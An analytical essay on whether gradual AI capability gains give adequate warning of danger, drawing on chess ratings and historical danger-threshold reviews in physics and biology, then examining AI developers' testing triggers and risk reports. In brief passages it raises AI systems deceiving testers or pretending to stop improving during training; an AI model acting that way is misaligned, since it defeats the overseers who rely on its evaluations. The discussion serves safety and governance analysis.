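The case for small steps depends on people learning something useful from each step about the next. This can fail even when progress is steady, as it did in chess. According to Andy Jones of Anthropic, chess engines improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years, yet a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

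Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the engine's rating minus the grandmaster's is D, the engine's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The table starts with an engine 880 points behind a grandmaster whose own strength never changes, and adds 50 points a year.

| Year | Engine's lead in Elo points | Engine's expected score |
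|---|---|---|
| 0 | −880 | 0.6% |
| 5 | −630 | 2.6% |
| 10 | −380 | 10% |
| 15 | −130 | 32% |
| 20 | +120 | 67% |
| 25 | +370 | 89% |
| 30 | +620 | 97% |

The engine gains 50 rating points every year, but its results hardly change for the first ten years and then change quickly. A 50-point gain raises its score by about 0.2 percentage points in the first year and by about 7 when the two players are level.

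Jones's yearly figure is about right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best engine's rating at 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year. Progress was also smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and only one worth about four years, in 2008, which was partly due to faster hardware in the tests.

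The other figures don't fit, because going from a 10% score to a 90% score takes about 760 points, or fifteen years' progress at 50 points a year. Ten years' progress only raises a score from 19% to 81%. The starting date is wrong too. If the best engine gained 50 points a year up to 2006, it stood at about 2600 in 2000, and a player would have needed a rating of about 2980 to score 90% against it. The highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and the computer Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. On the same trend, a grandmaster rated 2500 would have gone from scoring 90% to scoring 10% between about 1990 and 2006. These dates are approximate, because the engines earned their ratings mostly against each other. Still, engines went from usually losing to usually winning in about a decade without any jump in their strength.

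Either measure alone could mislead someone deciding when to assess an engine. The rating rises by 50 points every year, so no single year stands out. The score against grandmasters shows when the engine becomes dangerous to them, but it barely moves until the engine is close. Together they would have given years of warning, because anyone could have compared the engine's rating with a grandmaster's and worked out when the engine would catch up. Nobody can make that forecast for AI risk, because nobody knows what rating corresponds to the grandmaster's.

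Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue against taking comfort from smooth trends by comparing AI to a nuclear chain reaction in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more neutron on average, and grows if it releases slightly more than one, even though the underlying physics is the same. After a thousand generations, an average of 0.99 leaves almost nothing, while an average of 1.01 turns one neutron into about 21,000.

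Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the human brain, which is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but similar in layout. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the Moon. They add that AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, going by an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. At that pace, a model triples or quadruples in size in seven to nine months. They argue that nobody understands intelligence well enough to know how close AI is to a dangerous threshold, and they don't claim that a particular increase will cross it.

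Christiano finds the comparison with chimpanzees weak. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so there was no pressure for them to become even moderately good at it. AI developers do try to make every model useful, so he expects an AI at the chimpanzee's stage to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. This is a good reason to expect valuable abilities to appear gradually, but it applies less to abilities that nobody is trying to build or measure, such as deceiving testers.

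Some abilities may also appear late because they depend on many others. Suppose a cyberattack takes twenty steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks. At 90% it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Testers who tried only the whole attack would see almost no successes at first, while those who also tested the separate steps could see the danger growing.

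A clear warning helps only if people have time to act on it. In the discussion under Kulveit's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagined a new kind of AI that reaches a preschooler's level after one day of training and superintelligence after the next. This progress is continuous, but Byrnes thought it would bring none of the benefits Kulveit had listed. Kulveit answered that a developer with good oversight could still stop the training near human level. Another reader doubted that this would work, because a deceptive system might pretend to have stopped improving.

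A rough way to judge such cases is to divide the time between the first clear warning and the threshold by the time a response takes. If the warning comes a year ahead and a response takes three months, people have about four chances to correct a mistake. If it comes a day ahead, they have none unless the response is automated, which is roughly what Kulveit was proposing. A true jump gives no warning. Byrnes thought even two years might not be enough, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause.

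### More care and less room for error

People often confuse the claim that jumps attract more care with the claim that they leave less room for error. Both could be true. Physicists studied the atomic bomb before testing it, which is evidence that people take a visible danger point seriously, but that isn't a reason to prefer jumps. Kulveit's in-between systems give developers a chance to correct mistakes, but NASA had such a chance after almost every damaged O-ring and did not use it.

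In its 2025 document, OpenAI says that expecting a jump made it treat a weak model with unusual caution, as KR would have predicted. It then argues that gradual progress is safer. Brundage's memory of the GPT-2 release contradicts OpenAI's account of its caution, so that account is poor evidence that expecting a jump makes developers careful. Whether gradual progress is safer doesn't depend on what happened in 2019.

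If both claims are true, the worst case is a small capability gain that crosses a threshold nobody knew about. Developers would give it the light check they give any minor update, and they would have as little room for error as after a sudden jump.

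## Experiments with one clear danger point: from the atomic bomb to mirror life

KR cited the atomic bomb and CERN's collider as evidence that people stop and think before a visible threshold. Physicists did study the danger in both cases, though not always as carefully as KR's account suggests. Three more cases come from biology, and they are useful because the scientists involved could not promise that the experiments were safe.

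### Igniting the atmosphere

Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, raised the first of these worries in 1942. An atomic explosion is hot enough to fuse light nuclei, which releases more heat. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to sustain the reaction, one bomb might ignite the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that the reaction could not spread.

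Their reasoning survives in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. It compares the heat that fusing nitrogen would produce with the heat the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that two nuclei would react practically every time they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the ratio fell below three to one at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach.

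The first atomic test, in New Mexico, took place a year before the August 1946 report. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, but Teller admitted in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Even the 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

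It's hard to tell what would have happened if the answer had been worse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites a published interview in which Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent doesn't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number. Bethe told him in 2000, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

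Compton may still have meant what he said about stopping. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes his remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But he said so years after the war, when it required no sacrifice from him, and work on the bomb had never paused.

The conclusion itself has held up. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

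### The colliders

People inside the bomb project raised the worry about it themselves, but it was magazine readers who raised concerns about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start in 1999. Eric Johnson, a law professor, describes the episode in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). After Scientific American published an article about the collider, readers wrote in to ask whether it could create a black hole. The magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. He dismissed black holes but brought up strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more of the same. In the worst case, the Earth would become a dense ball about 100 metres across.

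Wilczek thought this was not plausible, but the press took it up, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists to write a report. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster:

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it must survive for a while.
- RHIC's collisions must be able to make such lumps.
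- The lumps must have a negative charge, because a positive lump would repel atomic nuclei.

They considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon as a natural experiment. Cosmic rays have hit it for billions of years, causing around 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei, without destroying it. They saw no reason to delay the machine. A second team, at CERN, reached the same conclusion in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, arguing that stars would explode more often than they do if such collisions were dangerous.

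The physics was probably right, but the teams handled the risk poorly. Kent found that the Brookhaven team, using one of its models, had estimated the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than about 1 in 10,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". The true risk could be zero, but at that upper limit the expected deaths would be 600,000 in a world of six billion. The CERN team had shown that the yearly risk was below about 1 in 500 million and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At that yearly limit, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be about 63%.

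After Kent complained, the Brookhaven team tightened its ceiling to 1 in 100,000, removed the word "comfortable" and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reauthorise the machine on the basis of the revised report. Jaffe and colleagues had a reasonable defence on the substance. They had always relied mainly on theory, and a flaw in the argument about the Moon does not make strangelets more likely.

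The reviewers also had a stake in the result. Johnson cites the judge Richard Posner, who noted that each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the data for his own work. One of the four, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question "absurd" and said the director had commissioned the report because ignoring the question would have damaged the laboratory's reputation.

RHIC provides something close to a controlled comparison for KR's claim. Jaffe and colleagues note that someone could have raised the strangelet question earlier, when Brookhaven and CERN began colliding heavy nuclei in less powerful machines. They thought the danger was immeasurably small in all these machines, but greater at the lower energies than at RHIC. They also knew of no earlier detailed study of what a strangelet would do. The conspicuous new machine therefore got the review, although they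 considered its predecessors slightly riskier.

RHIC's later history also fits KR, because the collider had a special review at its launch but then changed step by step without another. Johnson reports that it went on to collide copper and uranium as well as gold, ran for longer than its original ten years and reached many times the planned number of collisions. The 1999 report had not considered these changes. When Johnson and a colleague asked about them in 2014, physicists at Brookhaven answered that the collisions so far had caused "no issue". But a strangelet could grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed, like the crack under Liski and Salanié's skater. Brookhaven may still have been right not to commission another study, since the theoretical argument probably covers the upgrades as well.

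CERN was better prepared with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its managers commissioned a safety study that appeared in 2003, five years before the machine started, and later an update. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to those of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

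This argument has a well-known gap, because a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would usually fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The reviewers answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and those stars still exist. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat", and the LHC started that September. The 2003 panel was independent, but four of the five people who wrote the update worked in CERN's theory division.

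### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. Participants at a 1973 scientific meeting voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk, according to Judith Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. A panel under the biochemist Paul Berg responded in July 1974 with a public letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind gave self-copying DNA new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

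In this case researchers stopped before anyone had shown that the danger was real, though not all of them liked it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would slow cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required air locks, showers and bacteria that could not spread outside the laboratory. A few experiments had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous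 microbes. The statement also called for strict initial rules that would change as people learned more.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them in stages. The dates in the table come from Judith Johnson's history.

| Date | Change to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | First version takes effect |
| December 1978 | Revised version, with a standing procedure for later changes |
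| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with the bacterium *E. coli* K-12, and fewer reports to NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other organisms |
| July 1981 | Research with *E. coli* K-12 exempted |
| April 1982 | General revision, which keeps the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

Scientists used K-12 in about 80% of these studies, so within five years NIH had freed most of the field from its rules. This superficially resembles NASA's growing tolerance for damaged O-rings, with each small relaxation building on the last, but NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before a committee discussed it in public. From the end of 1978, the committee included more people who weren't biologists. The committee could also reject proposals. In 1981 two members proposed making the whole code voluntary, and the committee eventually voted 17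 to 3 for an alternative that kept it compulsory.

NIH had a reason to relax its rules besides the lack of accidents. It funded experiments on the risks, and biologists came to think that K-12 carrying foreign DNA was much less hazardous than they had feared. Asilomar is the best example here of small steps going well, because it began with a pause at a visible threshold and each later step came with new evidence and open debate.

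### Bird flu that spreads through the air

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for.

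The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, assessed the work when the teams tried to publish it, and in December 2011 recommended that the journals leave out the details. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, which lasted a year. During the pause, the board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its advice, and both appeared in full by mid-2012.

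Airborne spread between mammals was about as clear a danger point as biology offers, but this time the serious public assessment came after the researchers had crossed it. Both laboratories had safety precautions, and the work had gone through ordinary reviews because the US government was funding it, but those reviews had not led to a debate about whether anyone should create such a virus. Fouchier's team had also reached the threshold gradually, by passing the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, so no single transfer would have looked like the moment to stop.

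In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the United States paused funding for new experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The group thought building one would take at least another decade. Some of its members had worked towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala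 of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that line of research.

The warning about mirror life came further ahead of the danger than in any other case here, and it has won a good deal of support. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement signed at a 2025 conference at Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium.

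Binding rules are harder to find. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which suggests that much was still missing ten months after the warning.

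Some scientists also dispute the assessment. The immunologists' association AAI (2025) quotes a critic who thought the original report should have said more about possible immune responses and the many drugs that could work against mirror bacteria. If the critic is right, the danger may be smaller than the group believes, but that is a reason to study it further before anyone builds a mirror cell.

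The threshold is clear, but researchers approach it through small, useful steps. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them good medicines. According to Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes the idea as moving from theory towards practical feasibility. Agreeing not to build the finished cell is fairly easy, but deciding which parts to stop making is harder because each new part looks harmless by itself.

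### When the study itself is wrong

A careful assessment can still reach the wrong answer. This matters most when it reports a tiny probability, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is flawed. The overall risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

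A report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

The chance of a flaw is rarely negligible. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN team's argument for RHIC. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had inferred safety from the survival of planets and stars, but observers can exist only where planets and stars have survived, however rare that is. RHIC ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out and corrected for it.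 Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

Past some point, then, a lower probability estimate adds no reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. A second, independent argument helps more, because both would have to fail. Ord and colleagues praise Mangano's work with Steven Giddings for this reason. The pair argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would carry an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth. They also argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars.

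The weak point in the formula is P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is mostly guesswork. Jaffe and colleagues would presumably put it close to zero for RHIC, because all their theoretical reasons for expecting no disaster would still hold if they were wrong about cosmic rays. The same assumption would be much harder to justify for a new kind of AI, which has no well-tested theory behind it and no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival under cosmic rays.

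NASA's risk estimate for its Cassini probe is an example of false precision. In August 1999 the probe, carrying about 72 pounds of plutonium, flew close past the Earth to pick up speed. NASA had put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million. As part of that estimate, Eric Johnson reports, it put the chance that a software error would send the probe off course at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely. A few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used imperial units instead of metric ones.

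Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, was a more serious failure. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The mistake concerned the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when hit by neutrons. They expected lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, to do almost nothing because they thought it would absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which decays far too slowly to affect an explosion. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium and knocks out another neutron. The bomb therefore had much more tritium to burn than planned, along with extra neutrons to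 drive further reactions.

The same laboratory had been right about the atmosphere, but it had used a different method. The 1946 report assumed a worst case, in which nitrogen reacted as readily as possible. The designers of Castle Bravo made a best estimate and left out a reaction they thought unimportant. If they had also calculated a worst case in which both kinds of lithium produced tritium, they would have had good reason to prepare for a much larger explosion.

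### A rival's jump and the hydrogen bomb

All of these people were assessing their own next step. A sudden advance by a rival can have a very different effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date.

In October the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight who attended advised against it. Nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work, and the advisers thought a weapon with no natural limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians. The commissioners sided with them by three to two. President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950 and soon made the bomb an urgent priority. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952 and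 conducted the Castle Bravo test sixteen months later.

The surprise led to a careful assessment. Oppenheimer's committee considered the weapon's likely effects, the alternatives and how the Soviet Union might respond, a broader review than RHIC received. But the surprise also made the committee's advice easy to reject, because Truman's main concern was that the Soviet Union might build the bomb first.

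KR's argument covers a team that is about to cross a threshold itself. In a race, one team's jump also shocks its rivals, so it could make the leader more careful and everyone else less so. Gradual progress can intensify a race too, since each side keeps seeing the other make small gains, but it is less likely to produce a moment like August 1949, when a government discovers that it has years less than it thought.

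### How much these cases can prove

These cases suggest that people usually assess a danger once somebody has identified a specific act that might cause it. They are much weaker evidence that the assessment will be good, since the RHIC assessments contained elementary errors and Castle Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction.

These cases are also very few, and people remember them largely because the assessments became famous. If a laboratory crosses a clear threshold without a study and nothing happens, it leaves no report. The earlier heavy-ion machines would be missing from the record too if the RHIC panel had not happened to mention them. Nobody knows how many other cases are missing, so it's impossible to work out how often a visible threshold leads to an assessment.

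The physics reviews were all reassuring, so they don't resolve KR's doubt about whether a worrying answer would have stopped the work. The laboratories had nearly finished RHIC and the LHC when the final reviews came out, and stopping would have wasted years of work. Kent proposes agreeing on an acceptable level of risk beforehand, studying the risk well before the experiment, and involving experts who have nothing to gain from the experiment. None of the physics reviews fully met that standard.

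It is encouraging that biologists did pause when they were only unsure whether their work was dangerous. But the pause before Asilomar lasted about seven months and the one after the ferret experiments about a year. Both affected only some of the work in their fields, and scientists gave up far less than they would by abandoning a finished collider. Biologists' restraint over mirror bacteria won't really be tested until somebody is close to building one.

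Physicists knew in advance which step would start the collider. AI developers surprised by a sudden jump in capability would be more like the flu researchers, whose most serious review began after they had already made the virus.

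## The rules that decide which AI models get a full assessment

A developer can avoid that position by writing down triggers in advance, which are rules that make a new assessment compulsory after a set amount of change or elapsed time. Because the assessment does not depend on anyone feeling alarmed, triggers are the practical answer to KR's worry about small steps. How well they work depends on what the developer measures, which earlier model serves as the baseline, and whether elapsed time alone can require a new assessment.

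### Four times the compute, or six months

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic was to run preliminary checks on its models and do full testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested, or if the officer in charge of the policy ordered it. A model counted as notably more capable if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated.

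Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model does as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have with four times the training computation, its effective compute is four times as high, whether Anthropic used more chips or found a better method. The six-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks) and better prompting. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them directly.

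In a full assessment, Anthropic had to work out how people might use the model to cause catastrophic harm and test for the abilities they would need. It had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those abilities, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide them. It also had to forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of testing.

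The best feature of this rule was that Anthropic compared each model with the last fully tested one, so a series of small gains would eventually lead to full testing. If each model had 30% more effective compute than the one before, the sixth would need full testing.

Whether the compute limit or the clock came first depended on the speed of progress. A later version of Anthropic's policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, or 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months at ninefold growth, so the clock would trigger the test, but only 3.8 months at 81-fold growth, so the compute limit would trigger it sooner. A rule with only one of these limits would work badly at one of these speeds.

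The interval between assessments was originally three months. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late, having used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. KR worried that small steps in capability would make assessments both rarer and shallower, but a developer with a fixed number of testers may have to choose between frequent assessments and thorough ones.

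The first version also required a safety margin. Tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level, which would leave some room for error if full testing took place at every fourfold increase. Anthropic admitted that in one area its evaluations were not designed to establish this margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the rule for small steps partly relied on capabilities not jumping.

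### Risk Reports and the moving baseline

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Since version 3.0, it has published Risk Reports, which cover its models together and describe their dangers, the safeguards in place, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, requires a report "every 3-6 months". Each release comes with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, but not necessarily with a Risk Report.

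The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. The risks in question are chemical or biological weapons production, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. The earlier analysis could have appeared in any public document, such as a Risk Report or System Card.

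Because system cards count, the baseline can move with every release. Suppose the best model in the last Risk Report scored 100 on some measure of capability, and Anthropic regards a gain of 20 points as significant. Both figures are invented, as the policy gives none. Suppose Anthropic then releases five models, each eight points better than the last, and each system card analyses the relevant risks.

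| Release | Score | Gain over the last model with a system card | Gain since the last Risk Report | Separate analysis required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 8 | 8 | No |
| 2 | 116 | 8 | 16 | No |
| 3 | 124 | 8 | 24 | No |
| 4 | 132 | 8 | 32 | No |
| 5 | 140 | 8 | 40 | No |

Anthropic would have had to publish the analysis if it had gone from 100 to 140 in one release, but the five small steps never require it. KR predicted this pattern, but here it comes from the wording of a rule and would occur even if everyone at the company were equally worried about both routes. If only Risk Reports moved the baseline, the third release would have required an analysis.

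The five models in this example have all had some public assessment, since each has a system card. A system card can therefore reset the baseline for a Risk Report, even though Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness and coverage. The list of risks also uses the word "or", so on a literal reading an earlier model could count even if its public analysis dealt only with biological weapons.

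Under the calendar rule, each Risk Report must, when it is due, cover every publicly deployed model, including the fifth in the chain, however small the steps between them were. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, much as the earlier cost model used a single study for several steps.

A model can still wait up to about seven months for an assessment. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date may have to wait for the next report. Six months also contains more progress when the field moves faster. In Anthropic's example, effective compute triples in six months at the ordinary pace and grows ninefold at the doubled pace. The old compute limit would have triggered an earlier assessment at the doubled pace. Under the current rule, an earlier assessment depends on somebody deciding that a model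 is significantly more capable, and Lewis's objection that no scale properly measures the size of a gain applies to that decision.

Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With a fixed baseline, small gains across several models add up until they trigger a report. But once models have passed the baseline, nearly every new one needs a report, including models that add almost no risk. The last fully assessed model is a better baseline for most purposes, because small gains still add up between full assessments, and the baseline moves only when a newer model has been fully assessed.

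The value of regular reports also depends on how sound their arguments are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly bases its case against hidden, severe misalignment on experience with earlier Anthropic models. It lists as one limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience much weaker evidence.

### Models that never reach the public

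A trigger based on public release misses models that a developer uses only inside the company. This gap became more important on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. A company that pauses releases but not development can make a great deal of progress without setting off any release trigger.

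Version 3.4 has a separate rule for internal models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. It may make that determination some time after staff begin using the model. Small capability gains between internal models could also fail to trigger this rule if each model had its own public analysis, though without releases there would be fewer system cards to update the baseline for comparison.

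Risk Reports cover internal models that meet a similar test. At a minimum, they must include any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also discuss whether decisions it made between reports to start using such models still seem reasonable. This review is useful, but it happens after the model has been used on the company's own systems, perhaps for months.

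### A trigger based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which depends partly on how quickly its models are improving. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw without significant help from AI, and at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible and that progress will speed up further.

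This can pick up a change that no single release makes obvious. If a new model comes out every month, ninefold growth a year means each model gains about 20% over the last, and 81-fold growth means each gains about 44%. A 44% gain might not look like a leap, but after a year of them the total is nine times higher than after a year of 20% gains.

Something like this seems to have happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its current models' performance. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the judgement was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because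 one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Under version 3.4, at least one outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no individual model has, Anthropic could argue that the review is not yet required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for an outside review regardless.

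A threshold based on pace also misses steady progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. That makes sense for detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, which was Anthropic's aim. But models can also become dangerous through progress at a constant rate, so other triggers are needed to cover that risk.

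### Rules at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with numerical thresholds for when to test a model. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies later dropped those numbers, as Anthropic did with its own in 2026.

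OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold not addressed by its existing safeguards report. In principle, this rule handles small steps well because it depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold. A small improvement can require testing if it brings the model near the threshold, and a large one may not if the model remains far below it.

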